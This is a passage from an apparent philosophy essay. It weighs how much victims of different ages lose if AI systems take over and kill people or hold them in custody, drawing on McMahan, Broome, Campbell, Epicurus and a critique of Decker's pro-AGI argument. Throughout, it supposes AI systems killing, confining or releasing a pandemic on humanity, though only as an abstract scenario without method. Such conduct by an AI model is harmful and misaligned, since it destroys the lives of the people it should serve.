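The 30-year-old loses the most in every row, but the order of the other two can change. At 2% fading, the newborn loses more than the 80-year-old if her starting tie is above about 0.21, and more than the 30-year-old only if it is above about 0.77. Without fading, those thresholds drop to 0.12 and 0.62. So anyone who accepts McMahan's picture of infancy can be fairly confident that the newborn loses less than the 30-year-old, but not that she loses less than the 80-year-old.

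McMahan doesn't name a rate of fading, but one of his examples suggests it should be low. He describes a man of 60 who could live to 80 as strongly connected to himself throughout those twenty years. If the tie faded at 2% a year, it would still be 0.67 at 80, but at 5% it would be 0.37, which is hard to call strong. The Global Burden of Disease Study once discounted future years with the same arithmetic, but here a later year counts for less only because less of the present person's mental life carries through to it.

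The weights don't determine when in life death is worst, because that depends on how quickly a child's ties grow. McMahan admits that he can't place the peak with confidence, and that there is a case for putting it before adolescence. Millum thinks five-year-olds already have what strong ties require, since they understand past and future, have lasting memories, form close friendships and may fear death. If a five-year-old with 70 years left has a starting tie of 1, she loses 37.7, which is more than the 30-year-old does. In that case, the account supports the common view that an infant's death is the lesser loss, but not the further view that a young adult's death is worse than a small child's.

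In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan lists other reasons an infant's death might be less bad. Her life has no story under way, she has no investment in her future and no desires that give her a reason to go on living, and she has done nothing to deserve a future. The weights don't include any of these factors. McKerlie doubts that the missing story helps McMahan. If it is bad for a young woman that death interrupts the story of her life, it should be at least as bad for an infant never to have one, unless the infant's weak ties to her future make that matter less to her. In that case, the ties alone explain the difference.

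Other accounts give a similar ranking without relying on Parfit. Millum cites Peter Singer, who holds that killing a person is normally worse than killing another being because it defeats her many preferences about the future, and Joel Feinberg, who holds that the interests that matter most are aims such as writing a book or raising a family. A newborn has no such preferences or aims, so someone who rejects McMahan's treatment of identity might still rank the newborn's loss below the 30-year-old's.

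### Bradley's defence of plain subtraction

McMahan objected that the life comparative account makes the very beginning of existence the worst time to die. Bradley accepts that implication. In *The Worst Time to Die* (2008), he maintains that death is typically worse the earlier it occurs, and he attacks the argument he takes McMahan to be relying on. According to that argument, if the life comparative account is right, someone who dies seconds after beginning to exist suffers a terrible loss. Never existing is no loss to anyone, so it would be extremely important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die that soon. The argument concludes that the account is wrong, because preventing such an existence isn't important at all.

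Bradley denies that it is always important to prevent a great loss. Suppose a doctor cures a man of a deadly disease, and ten years later he dies of something else, losing another ten years he would have lived. The cure helped to bring about that later loss, since without it he would already have been dead. But he can't complain that the doctor deprived him of those last ten years, because he wouldn't have had them without the cure either. Similarly, preventing a doomed embryo from existing gives it none of the years it would have lost. Millum thinks Bradley is right, and notes that McMahan makes the same point later in his book.

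Millum rebuilds the argument from McMahan's remarks on miscarriage. Many people believe that we begin to exist at conception, and by McMahan's estimate two of every three conceptions end in natural death before birth. If those were the worst deaths, societies would spend heavily on preventing them. In 2008, the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths, against about 2.5 million other deaths, yet the National Institutes of Health, with a budget of almost $31 billion, spent only a small part of one institute's money on research into preventing miscarriage. Bradley has suggested that a loss might be huge and still matter little if the one who suffers it has a low moral status. Millum replies that people normally judge how much a harm matters by how bad it is for the one harmed, and that their indifference to miscarriage looks like a judgement that the harm is small.

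This version of the argument counts against plain subtraction for embryos. It is much weaker for newborns, since hospitals work hard to save them and few people are indifferent to their deaths. A defender of plain subtraction could also deny that embryos are the same individuals as the people they become, and start the count at birth. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, puts the start earlier, when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. But even if he's right, we can't infer from the low spending on miscarriage whether a newborn's tie to their future is nearer to 0.1 or to 0.7.

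### Broome's objections about time

The philosopher John Broome has objected that an account on which interests change with time gives incoherent advice. In an example that Millum discusses, a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless a doctor treats it now, and the doctor can treat only one of them. The adult now has a much stronger interest in the years after that date. If the patients are the newborn and the 30-year-old of the running example, the newborn's interest is about 1.6 and the adult's is about 7.1. Thirty years later, the former newborn is 30 with 43 years to lose, a loss of 28.8, and the adult is 60 with 15 years to lose, a loss of 13. So it seems that the doctor should treat the adult now and then, if she could, reverse her choice when the disease was about to kill the other patient.

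Millum answers that the account measures a death by the victim's ties at the time she dies. The doctor should treat the newborn, because otherwise the newborn will die as a woman of 30. Dossena reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the former newborn will have a strong interest in living on at 30 whichever patient the doctor treats, so the doctor should take that interest into account now. The objection fails against this version of the account. It also follows that if an AI takeover let everyone live for thirty years before killing them, the newborn would lose 28.8 at that point, against 3.8 if the AI systems killed her at once.

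The figures rank deaths by how much each takes from the victim when it happens. They don't rank whole futures, so they don't show that killing her at once would be kinder, and nobody should kill people early to make the figures smaller. McMahan considered a similar case, in which a doctor can save a day-old infant who will then die of the same condition at about 35. Saving him makes his eventual death a much greater misfortune, but McMahan thinks the doctor clearly should save him. The infant's present interest is weak, but it favours life, and he will never have a later interest that an early death would have served better.

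McMahan replies to another of Broome's cases, slightly altering the ages. At 30, a woman has strong ties to herself at 95, but at 90 those ties are weak. At 90 she could have a painful treatment that would give her five more years. On McMahan's account, having the treatment seems to be against her interest at 90 but in her interest at 30, so at 30 she would have reason to stop herself from refusing it later. Broome thinks it can't be right that she ought at one time to frustrate what she ought to do at another. McMahan first points out that the case is impossible if the ties are memories, because any memory of being 30 that she has at 95 must have been somewhere in her brain at 90. He then offers a better case, an atheist who will convert to Christianity at 90 and lose his faith again by 95.

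In the end McMahan accepts the conclusion and argues that it isn't absurd. Parfit's young Russian socialist signs away the estates he will one day inherit, because he expects age to corrupt his ideals, and many readers don't find him irrational. This defence will satisfy only those who already think that what is prudent for a person can change with age.

Broome's deepest disagreement with McMahan is over whether asking how death harms someone is the same as asking how living benefits her. In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome treats these as the same question, and on that premise he argues that one reading of McMahan's account ranks lives in a circle. If we list a life's well-being in successive periods, (1, −1, 4) is a better life than (1, 1, 1), which is better than (1). But someone at the end of the first period, with strong ties to the second and hardly any to the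 third, might have an interest in dying then, which makes (1) look better than (1, −1, 4). McMahan replies that the last comparison is about her interest at that moment, while the other two are about which life is better, so there is no contradiction.

The reply works, but it commits him to saying that his account doesn't measure how good a life is as a whole, or how much worse a death makes it. That is why he calls an early death a "lesser misfortune" rather than "less bad".

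Broome also says that even if his interest in living was weak when he was an infant, from where he stands now it would have been a great loss to him to die then. McMahan answers that such a backward-looking interest can never be frustrated, because if Broome had died in infancy, there would have been no adult to look back. And if such interests counted morally, people's gladness at having been born would also count against contraception.

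### When custody looks worse than death

Custody raises a problem that Millum first describes for illness. A newborn whose life in custody is half as good as an ordinary one will be worse off at 10, at 30 and at 60, when her ties to herself are strong. Millum thinks a lasting disability should be counted by what a person loses at each time she lives with it. If custody is counted in the same way, the newborn loses 36.5 QALYs from custody and 3.8 from death. Custody then appears nearly ten times worse for her than death, even though each year of it is worth living.

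Millum answers that we must compare the outcomes for one child from a single standpoint, the time at which somebody determines whether she lives. From that standpoint, her ordinary life is worth 3.8 to her, her life in custody 1.9 and death nothing, so custody is better for her than death.

But when the choice is between different children, Millum welcomes the strange result that preventing one child's blindness can count for more than preventing another's death. A hospital has a limited supply of a drug for an illness that kills some newborns and blinds others. He assumes that lives last 80 years, that blindness halves the value of a year, and that a newborn's death counts for a quarter of the years it takes. Preventing one case of blindness then gains 40 healthy years, and preventing one death gains 20. He adds, however, that the children who would otherwise die are plausibly worse off,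 which is a reason to give them priority.

The takeover figures make the result much more extreme. With a starting tie of 0.1 and 2% fading, sparing one newborn a lifetime of half-quality custody would count for more than saving nine other newborns who would go on to live ordinary lives. With Millum's starting tie of a quarter and no fading, it would count for as much as saving two. Probably few people would accept the first result, and many would be reluctant to accept the second. This is a reason to doubt either that a newborn's tie is as low as 0.1 or that ties should guide such choices at all.

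Weighting by ties also discounts future suffering. At bad custody's rating of −0.25, death would spare the newborn 18.3 QALYs' worth of bad life, but only about 1 after weighting by her ties. McMahan doesn't think weak ties should shrink the reason to prevent suffering in this way. He imagines a fetus that a doctor can save only for a few weeks of mild pleasure, some neutral years and then months of intense suffering before death. The fetus has almost no present interest in avoiding that suffering, yet he believes saving it would be wrong. He considers a version of his account in which weak ties reduce the reason to provide future goods but not the reason to prevent future suffering. Goods can still compensate for suffering in the same life, so this version wouldn't favour death for a newborn whose custody was mostly pleasant with some pain.

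### Campbell's circle

Tim Campbell's objection concerns choices among several people. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* describes Campbell's case, in which a rescuer can bring about one of three outcomes for two newborns, Alex and Ben.

| Outcome | Alex dies | Ben dies |
|---|---|---|
| X | in infancy | at 80 |
| Y | at 30 | at 80 |
| Z | at 70 | in infancy |

Y seems better than X, because Alex gets thirty years and Ben loses nothing. Z seems better than Y to anyone who would save a young adult before a newborn. And X seems better than Z, because if only one of the two infants can survive, it should be the one who would live longer. So each outcome is worse than one of the others. The weights used here produce the same cycle. Between Y and Z, Alex loses 27.5 by dying at 30 and Ben loses 4.0 by dying in infancy, which favours Z. Between X and Z, Alex loses 3.8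 by dying in infancy and Ben loses 4.0, which narrowly favours X.

Campbell avoids the circle by denying that the rescuer should save young adults before newborns. McMahan keeps that judgement and accepts the circle. He explains that the same forty years of Alex's life, from 30 to 70, matter more in some comparisons than in others. If Alex will reach 30 whatever the rescuer does, he will have a strong interest in those years, but if the alternative is that he dies in infancy, he would then never acquire that interest.

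Campbell then asks what the rescuer should do when all the outcomes are available. McMahan would choose Y, although he would choose Z if X were impossible. So he also has to reject the principle that removing an option nobody would choose shouldn't change the choice among the rest. He replies that with X available, Alex is no longer certain to reach 30, which puts him in the same position as Ben. Alex also couldn't reasonably complain about dying at 30, because if the rescuer had ruled out Y for his sake, she should have chosen X, and he would have died in infancy.

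This explains the circle but doesn't remove it. A rescuer who has settled on Z must switch to Y when she learns of an option she would never take, and many people will find that hard to accept. Plain subtraction avoids the problem. X contains 80 years of life, Y contains 110 and Z contains 70, so Y ranks first whichever other options are available. The objection is a problem for ranking takeovers by adding up the weighted losses of people of different ages. It doesn't affect the loss to any one person, since comparing her own death with custody doesn't create a circle.

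### Who loses most if a takeover kills everyone

If AI systems killed everyone within an hour, newborns would lose the most by plain subtraction. On McMahan's account, those who lose the most would be between early childhood and early adulthood. Part of this dispute is about which quantity to call the loss. McMahan doesn't deny that the newborn has the most good life taken from her, and Broome could grant that the 30-year-old has a much stronger interest in the life she loses. If Broome is right that the harm of death just is the good that living would have done, the strength of a person's ties to her future doesn't affect the harm, and the newborn loses most.

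Looking at deaths that don't involve infants would help decide whether ties belong in the measure. McKerlie, drawing on a suggestion of McMahan's, notes that people may be reacting to what a newborn is, rather than judging her interests weak. They may not see the death of so undeveloped a being as a tragedy, however much she loses. In that case her loss is still 73, and her status explains why people don't rank it first. An adult who is about to lose his memory and character has full moral status but weak ties to his future. If he would lose little by dying just before the change, ties matter in their own right, and McMahan's explanation of the newborn's case gains support. If he would lose as much as anyone with the same years ahead, the explanation based on her status looks better.

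The strength of a newborn's ties to its future also matters. Psychologists can find out what infants retain and how far temperament lasts into adult life, but someone still has to convert those findings into a number on a scale where an adult's tie is 1. McMahan's description of infancy rules out anything near 0.77. Figures slightly above or below 0.21 are easier to defend, so the evidence about infants could well determine whether the newborn loses more than the 80-year-old.

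For most of the people killed, the loss would be nearly the same on both accounts. Anyone past early childhood starts with a tie to her future near 1, and if that tie doesn't fade, her loss is about the same on both. If it fades slowly, the difference between the accounts grows only as the lost future gets longer.

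## The Epicurean view: being killed costs the victim nothing

Plain subtraction and McMahan's account both assume that someone who no longer exists can have lost something. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, denied this. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he advises his reader to get used to the idea that death is nothing to us. Good and evil require awareness, he argues, and death takes all awareness away. While we exist, death hasn't come, and once it has come, we don't exist. He adds that it's foolish to dread something that will cause no distress when it arrives.

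If Epicurus is right, the 30-year-old whom AI systems kill instantly and painlessly loses none of the 45 QALYs that the subtraction gives as her loss.

### Experience and existence

Epicurus left only a few lines of argument, so modern defenders have had to spell out the steps. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, bases the argument on experience:

1. A state of affairs is bad for a person only if she can experience it at some time.
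2. She can experience a state of affairs only if it begins before her death.
3. Her being dead doesn't begin before her death.
4. So her being dead isn't bad for her.

The philosopher Christopher Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, rejects the Epicurean view, but he sets out a version that asks only that the victim exist:

1. A state of affairs is good or bad for a person only if it obtains at a time when she exists.
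2. When she is dead, she doesn't exist.
3. So her being dead is neither good nor bad for her.

Nobody can experience anything without existing, so the experience version assumes everything the existence version does and more, which makes it easier to attack. An Epicurean who has to give up the claim about experience can still rely on the claim about existence.

Both conclusions are about being dead. Rosenbaum distinguishes this from dying, a process that happens to a living person and can hurt, and from the moment of death, which may take no time. He thinks the nonexistence afterwards is what people dread and what Epicurus meant to reassure them about.

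### The modern case for Epicurus

Rosenbaum's first premise is that nothing is bad for a person unless she can experience it. He supports it with two examples. A man who has never been able to hear can't suffer from a dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony, and a woman born without a sense of smell can't suffer from the stench of a cigar. Rosenbaum thinks the premise best explains these cases, and the dead can't experience anything.

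On his account, a person can experience a state of affairs only if it can affect her, but she needn't notice it. Someone exposed to low-level radiation, for example, experiences it in this sense even if she is unaware of it. Since effects come after their causes, nothing that begins after she has ceased to exist can affect her. Things done to her corpse don't affect her either, because she isn't her corpse.

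Rosenbaum's examples don't prove as much as he needs. Deafness protects the man from a bad performance, but it also means he'll never hear a good one, and most people would count that as a loss. Deprivation theorists, who already agree that the dead have no bad experiences, would say the same of death. Rosenbaum could answer that the deaf man, unlike the dead, still exists to go without the music. But that answer depends on the man's existence rather than on his ability to experience what he is missing.

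Rosenbaum argues that, in general, someone who loses a thing is around afterwards without it. A woman who loses her business to her creditors is still there without the business, but someone who dies isn't there without her life. Rosenbaum concludes that death is so unlike ordinary losses that anyone who calls it a bad loss needs a special argument. Sumner, another philosopher, thinks a loss requires only that the person who suffers it once existed. The two agree on all the facts about death, and it's hard to see what further fact would settle which of them is right about what a loss is.

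An Epicurean also has to explain why nearly everybody fears being dead. Rosenbaum borrows one explanation from the Roman Epicurean poet Lucretius, who argued that when people pity themselves at the thought of animals tearing at their corpse, they are unknowingly imagining that they will be there to feel it. Rosenbaum adds that centuries of belief in an afterlife may have left even unbelievers with a vague fear of what comes next, and that people may confuse being dead with dying. These explanations fit less well when, for example, a woman minds dying at thirty because she wants to see her children grow up, since she isn't imagining herself as a corpse.

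Later Epicureans have tried to soften the view. David Hershenov holds that more life can be good for a person even though death can't be bad for her. James Stacey Taylor, as Frugé reports him, thinks death can be a harm *for* a person without being a harm *to* her. Both positions make the view easier to accept, but they may concede most of what the deprivation account claims.

### What the view leaves standing

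The Epicurean argument doesn't make a painful death less bad. If AI systems released a pandemic, an Epicurean would count the terror as well as every day of sickness. Rosenbaum compares someone who dreads a root canal with someone who dreads being dead. The first suffers both from the anticipation and in the dentist's chair, while the second suffers only from the anticipation. Epicurus thought the fear of being dead was groundless, but a groundless fear still hurts. Suppose the 30-year-old sees the takeover coming and spends her last month in such terror that its quality weight is −1. She loses about 0.17 QALYs compared with an ordinary month. An Epicurean would count that loss but not the years she would otherwise have lived.

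An Epicurean has a harder time explaining why killing is wrong. The obvious objection to a painless murder is that it robbed the victim of her life, and an Epicurean can't say that. He can point to the survivors' grief, but this doesn't explain why it would be wrong to kill a hermit. McMahan's explanation, that killing violates the respect owed to persons, serves him better because it doesn't depend on how much the victim had left to lose. Rebello (2019), in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, mentions two other explanations, that killing treats a person as a mere means or that it shows a vicious character. Rebello is sympathetic to the objection that Epicureans can't explain the wrongness of killing, but doesn't press it, because what makes killing wrong is a surprisingly complex question even for people who think death is bad.

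Hershenov says killing someone is wrong when it prevents her from enjoying the good things a longer life would have given her. This sounds right, but it's awkward for an Epicurean. Killing her prevents that enjoyment only by making her dead. If preventing it makes killing her wrong, it's hard to see why it doesn't also make being dead bad for her.

An Epicurean could also appeal to doubt, since nobody has proved that Epicurus was right. A demolition crew that isn't sure a building is empty has a reason not to blow it up, even if it turns out that nobody was inside. Likewise, anyone who might be wrong about death has a reason, for the victim's sake, not to kill her. This reason gets weaker as the killer becomes more confident in the Epicurean view. Someone who is 90% sure of it, and who otherwise accepts the subtraction, would count the 30-year-old's 45 years as an expected loss of 4.5 years.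 But moral rules against killing aren't normally weaker for people who are confident in their view of death, so doubt can't fully explain those rules.

### Ranking the outcomes

On the Epicurean view, a painless killing is no worse for the 30-year-old than no takeover at all. It is also no worse than good custody, even though good custody would have given her 45 years worth living, at a weight of 0.5. Bad custody is worse for her than being killed, because she would live through 45 years at a weight of −0.25, a loss of 11.25 QALYs, whereas death is not bad for her. On the deprivation account, death is also better than bad custody, but only because it spares her those years.

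A strict Epicurean can't say that she benefits from escaping bad custody by dying, because on that view death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies. Andrew Pavelich accepts this consequence in the case of mercy killing, arguing that it can be good to kill someone in severe agony, but not good *for* the sufferer. So the 11.25 measures how bad custody would be for her, not any benefit to her from dying.

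Compared with no takeover, someone in custody at a weight of 0.5 loses 22.5 QALYs, and an Epicurean can count this loss because she is alive to experience it. If the AI systems kill her instead, he has to say that she loses nothing. His view therefore has the stranger implication that they would harm her more by leaving her with a life worth living than by killing her.

Epicurus might have denied that she loses anything in comfortable custody. He thought pleasure was freedom from bodily pain and mental distress, and that bread and water give a hungry person as much pleasure as a feast. People whom AI systems kept fed, safe and calm would lack little of what he valued. This removes the odd result for the gentlest kinds of custody, but not for a life that contains a fair amount of pain and worry and that the person is still glad to have.

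An Epicurean who counts only harms to existing people must hold that a takeover can do less harm by killing everyone than by killing most people. If AI systems painlessly killed nine people in ten, the survivors would grieve, and many might starve. If they painlessly killed everyone in the same instant, nobody would be left to grieve or starve, so on this view nobody would be harmed. The Epicurean can still say that the extinction would be very wrong, and that a world without people is worse in some way that isn't worse for anybody. But he can't say that it would harm the people killed, which most people would mention first.

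### Harms that nobody notices

Nagel objected to Epicurus that a man suffers a misfortune if his friends betray him behind his back or false rumours ruin his reputation, even if he never finds out. Rosenbaum replies that his premise requires only that the man be able to experience the betrayal, and the man might have found out. Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, add medical examples, such as a cancer that is bad for the patient before anyone detects it. Rosenbaum's reply also works here, since the cancer is already affecting the patient.

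It works less well if we change the case. Suppose the friends betray the man in another country, leave no trace, and are certain never to mention the betrayal or act on it, so nothing about it could ever reach him. Rosenbaum must then say the betrayal isn't bad for him. Anyone who disagrees should reject the experience version. The existence version still allows the betrayal to be bad for him, because he was alive when it happened.

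But the existence version has trouble with comas like the one Nagel imagined. Suppose AI systems put the 30-year-old into a dreamless coma for 45 years and then let her die. She exists throughout, so the existence version allows the coma to be a terrible misfortune for her, as most people would say it is. Yet it implies that she would have lost nothing if the AI systems had killed her at the start. It's hard to believe that so much depends on whether her heart is beating. An Epicurean could reply that the coma isn't bad for her either, because she can't experience it. But he would then be back to requiring that she be able to experience a misfortune, and his requirement would be stricter than Rosenbaum's, since her living body can still be affected.

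### When is death bad for the person who dies?

Epicurus's remark that death and the person are never there together also suggests an argument about timing:

1. Anything that is bad for a person is bad for her at some time.
2. There is no time at which death is bad for the one who dies.
3. So death isn't bad for the one who dies.

Deprivation theorists have offered several answers. George Pitcher and Steven Luper think death is bad for a person before it happens. If AI systems are going to kill the 30-year-old in June, it's already true in May that she won't get the decades she is counting on. McClure locates the badness in the instant before death, when death and better futures were both open to her. Someone caught between Scylla and Charybdis is badly off before either monster eats her. Rebello doubts that any event can be bad for someone before it happens. It's also odd to assign a loss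 of 45 years to an instant in which she may have felt well.

Ben Bradley says that death is bad for the woman in the example *after* she dies. He wants death to be bad in the same way as ordinary injuries, and a broken leg is bad for a runner during the weeks when she would otherwise have been running. If the woman is killed at 30, she is worse off at 31 than she would have been, and so on until 75. Adding up the shortfalls gives 45, the same result as the subtraction. This answer requires a person who no longer exists to be doing worse than she would have been. The comparison works if she counts as having a well-being of zero at 31, but Epicureans would say that she has no level of well-being at all then.

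Fred Feldman answers that death is *always* bad for her. Her 30 years are worth less to her than 75 would have been, and that comparison doesn't become true on any particular date. Bradley objects that this makes death a special case, since we don't say that a broken leg is eternally bad. Harry Silverstein relied on a similar picture of time, in which future events exist just as distant places do. On his view, a person can grieve over her own death just as she can grieve over the death of a friend overseas. Rosenbaum replies that someone can dread an event that never happens to her, as people in Britain in the early 1940s dreaded a Nazi invasion that never came.

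The remaining option is to deny the first premise and say that death is bad for the victim, but at no particular time. Solberg and Gamlund favour something close to this. Never having had an education, or children, can be bad for a person although nobody can say when it was bad, and a successful vaccine is good for a person because an illness never happens. These are good examples, but in each the person lives for decades without the education, the children or the illness, so an Epicurean can place the harm or benefit somewhere in her life without giving an exact date.

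Frugé thinks that the deprivation account doesn't need any of these answers. It compares a life of 30 years with one of 75, and doesn't claim that death puts a person into a bad condition. In each life, all the good things happen while the person is there to enjoy them, so a deprivation theorist can agree that nothing raises or lowers her well-being when she doesn't exist. On this account, death is bad in the way that missing a train is bad, because of what would have come next. To reject this, an Epicurean has to say that the good years she would have had are of no value to her as things turned out. The dispute seems to depend on that claim, which Frugé argues has intolerable consequences for ordinary decisions.

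### The time before birth

Lucretius wrote that the ages before we were born were nothing to us, and that they are a mirror of the time after our deaths. His argument challenges the deprivation account. If it's bad for the 30-year-old to miss years at the end of her life, it should also be bad for her to have missed years at the beginning, but hardly anyone minds not having been born sooner.

*Is Death Bad?* (2020), an essay on the website 1000-Word Philosophy, considers the reply that perhaps we should lament both the time before our birth and the time after our death, but finds this hard to believe and harder to do. A takeover that killed everybody would make it easier to lament being born late. Ordinarily, someone born ten years earlier would probably also have died ten years earlier, and so would not have lived longer. If everyone dies on the same day, though, being born ten years earlier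 means living ten years longer, and people might well say that the children had been born too late.

Nagel answered Lucretius by denying that we could have been born much earlier. Anyone born long before the 30-year-old would have been someone else, but she could have lived to 75. Rosenbaum replies that if the time of our birth is essential to who we are, so is the time of our death. This doesn't seem right, because most people find it easy to suppose that a woman who died in an accident might have missed it and lived, and harder to suppose that she might have come from a different egg and sperm. A better objection to Nagel is that fertility clinics can store embryos for years. A woman who began as a frozen embryo could perhaps have been born a decade earlier, and few people would call her parents' delay a misfortune for her.

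Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer argue from our preference for future pleasures over past ones. The philosopher Cyr retells their example in *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*. You wake in a hospital that is testing a drug, which gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. The nurse doesn't know whether you had the drug yesterday or will have it tomorrow. You hope it's tomorrow. Brueckner and Fischer conclude that death deprives us of something we care about, while being born late deprives us only of something we are indifferent to.

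Jens Johansson objected that what is good for someone doesn't depend on whether he cares about it. Not being tortured is good even for a man who has trained himself not to care about pain. Brueckner and Fischer now say that death is bad because it is rational to care about the future pleasures it takes, and not rational to care in the same way about past ones. Johansson replied that if he had been born earlier, it would have been rational for him to care about the pleasures of those extra years. Cyr defends Brueckner and Fischer by insisting that we judge what it's rational to care about from a single point in time. From where a person stands now, the years before her birth are over, whatever she would have thought of them if she had lived through them. This makes their position consistent, but it doesn't show that preferring the future is rational. A follower of Lucretius would say that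 this preference is what he is trying to cure.

McMahan's time-relative interest account suggests another answer, which doesn't need that general preference. Being killed defeats the 30-year-old's interest in her future, but her late birth defeated no interest, because nobody had ties to the years she was missing before she began to exist. McClure reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. At any moment a person has many possible futures but only one past, so comparing her life with the better options open to her never gives her a complaint about when she was born.

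An Epicurean can reply that the 30-year-old's interest in her future disappears when she does, so death removes the interest instead of thwarting it. Lucretius's symmetry argument and the replies to it refute neither the deprivation account nor Epicurus.

### Can an Epicurean have a reason to go on living?

Eric Olson thinks that Epicureans who want their view to be of more than academic interest must hold that a longer life is never better for someone than a shorter one, and that nobody ever has a self-interested reason to avoid death. During an AI takeover, someone who believed this would have no reason, for her own sake, to try to escape being killed.

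Epicurus said that the wise person neither rejects life nor fears its end. He mocked people who claim that it's best to die as soon as possible, pointing out that nothing stops them. Just as a sensible person chooses the most pleasant meal and not simply the largest, he said, the wise seek the most pleasant time and not merely the longest. An Epicurean therefore has reason to enjoy whatever years he gets, but that doesn't give him a reason to get more of them.

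McMahan suggested in 1988 that someone could accept Epicurus's argument and still think it good to go on living. The benefits of living come while a person exists, so the argument doesn't rule them out. Hershenov's similar view gives the 30-year-old a reason to run, because 45 more years would be good for her. But if she chooses those years by comparing them with nothing, she is making the same comparison that the deprivation account makes. Rebello argues that if an Epicurean accepts that dying now would leave her worse off than living on, and objects only to words like "bad" and "misfortune", the dispute is about style. If the Epicurean rejects the comparison itself, then nobody has a self-interested reason to prolong her life or to end it, even in agony.

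Frugé argues that the Epicurean view also undermines our everyday reasoning about what is good for us. Suppose that only good things within a person's actual lifetime can count for her. Almost every choice, including what to cook for dinner, has some unpredictable effect on how long she lives, so she can't know which good things count until she knows when she will die. In one of his examples, someone who calculates perfectly compares two options that might lead to various lives. The ordinary expected values are 83 points for the option she chooses and 76 for the alternative. If we leave out everything that would have come after the date on which she actually dies, the figures become 72.5 and 96. A total can rise because bad years after that date are left out too. On this view, she chose the worse option even though she reasoned perfectly. Frugé says he is more confident that our everyday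 reasoning about what is good for us is modestly reliable than that death can never make us worse off.

An Epicurean could answer that her lifetime isn't settled when she is choosing, so she may judge each possible life by what it would be worth to her if she lived it. This preserves her reason to eat dinner and her reason to run for her life. But judging lives this way will also lead her to prefer a life of 75 years to one of 30, so her Epicurean view would then apply only to people who are already dead.

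### Deaths that add nothing to the burden of disease

The Epicurean view would have large consequences for health policy. The Global Burden of Disease Study counts disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Solberg and Gamlund report that a death just after birth counts as 86 DALYs, and by the same method a death at 15 counts as 71. If death is no loss to those who die, both figures should be zero. Only the years people spend ill would count, so a fatal heart attack during sleep would add less to the total than chronic back pain.

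If death costs the victim nothing, some medical successes would look like failures. Suppose a treatment saves newborns from a disease that would have killed them painlessly, but leaves them partly deaf. Counting only harm to the infants themselves, the disease adds nothing to the burden of disease without the treatment, but with it adds to that burden for as long as they live.

Solberg and Gamlund point out that an Epicurean can still give reasons for saving lives, because deaths are bad for families, friends and society. Age would matter much less, or not at all, in choosing whom to save, though a hospital might still prefer 30-year-olds to 70-year-olds because the younger patients have young children and jobs. Solberg and Gamlund object that this leaves too little reason to save orphans, people without friends or people whose work nobody needs, and that doctors mainly save patients for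 the patients' own sake. The objection would be especially strong after a takeover that killed most people. A survivor might have no family left and do no work that anybody valued. An Epicurean could then find hardly any reason to stop AI systems from killing her too, except to spare her suffering.

An Epicurean health minister could respond by counting the years that treatment adds as benefits. Saving the newborn would then be worth 86 years and saving the 15-year-old 71. She would have the same priorities as a minister who thinks death is bad, and would differ only in counting the years as benefits of treatment instead of harms of death.

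### Decker on extinction

The blogger Nicholas Decker applies the Epicurean view to AI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that everyone alive is going to die anyway, and that the only plausible way to prevent this is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. He calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen." He favours some safety work, but he would develop AGI at a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI entirely.

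He takes the Epicurean view that people fear death while they live, but that once it occurs it is "a matter of complete indifference to us" and harms only the living. He compares death to sleep, and asks whether it would matter to him if he died overnight and someone woke with his memories and experience. The comparison doesn't help much with extinction, because nobody would wake up.

He also believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. We already accept small risks every day for lesser pleasures.

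Decker's remark about shuffling deaths depends on the Epicurean premise. Without it, the 30-year-old who dies now instead of at 75 loses 45 QALYs. Decker says that if death itself is bad, its timing isn't a big deal, which may be true. But on the deprivation account, death is bad because of the life the victim loses, not in itself. If we accept the Epicurean premise, no one loses anything in a painless extinction, and his conclusion follows easily.

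But the same premise undermines the offer of immortality. Suppose AGI would either kill the 30-year-old painlessly or give her the 1,400 years of the long-custody example, but in freedom and at a weight of 1. Without AGI she would live her ordinary 45 more years. Someone who accepts plain subtraction should take the gamble if the chance of death is below about 97%, because a 3.2% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 45 years. The 97% limit exists because the 45 years are worth something and she could lose them.

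Olson's strict Epicurean thinks that a longer life is never better than a shorter one, so he has no reason to want the 1,400 years. To him, immortality isn't worth any risk, and no risk of a painless death would deter him. Epicurus similarly thought that understanding death makes a mortal life enjoyable by "taking away the yearning after immortality".

Hershenov's Epicurean thinks that extra years of life are good but that a person loses nothing by dying. If he applies both claims without qualification, he should accept any gamble that offers some chance of more life. At 30, for example, he should accept a 99% chance of dying today for a 1% chance of living to 76 instead of 75. Nobody would advise this. To avoid this conclusion, he must count the 45 years he would have lived without the gamble as a benefit he loses if it fails. But then he loses 45 years of good life by dying today, and in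 an extinction everyone loses whatever good life they had left.

Decker can argue that death is no loss to the person who dies, or that more life is valuable, but he can't use the first claim to dismiss the harm of extinction and the second to recommend AGI. If he keeps the second, he may still reach his conclusion, because 1,400 years is a great deal to gain. He would then need to estimate how likely AGI is to kill people and how likely it is to give them long lives, and to consider whether waiting a few years would lower the risk. The essay compares developing AGI with never developing it, but the case for accepting a high risk is much weaker if a safer version might come later.

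Decker might instead base his case on what people want. He says it's more responsible to care about the preferences of those who are alive now. He can consistently think that death won't matter to people once they are dead and still respect their present wish for immortality. But almost everyone also has a strong present wish not to be killed or have their children killed, and these wishes count in the same way. He gives no evidence that people would accept the bargain. The daily risks he mentions, such as driving, are tiny compared with the substantial risk he defends, and people who refused the bargain would face that risk too.

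A reader made a related objection in the comments. If the standard is the welfare of people alive now, the vast populations that AGI might spread across the galaxy count for little, and hastening the deaths of living people matters a great deal.

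## How good life under AI rule would be for the person living it

Anyone who cares about the welfare of people alive now has to ask how well the survivors of a takeover would live. The quality weights in the running example, 0.5 for ordinary custody and −0.25 for bad custody, are assumptions.

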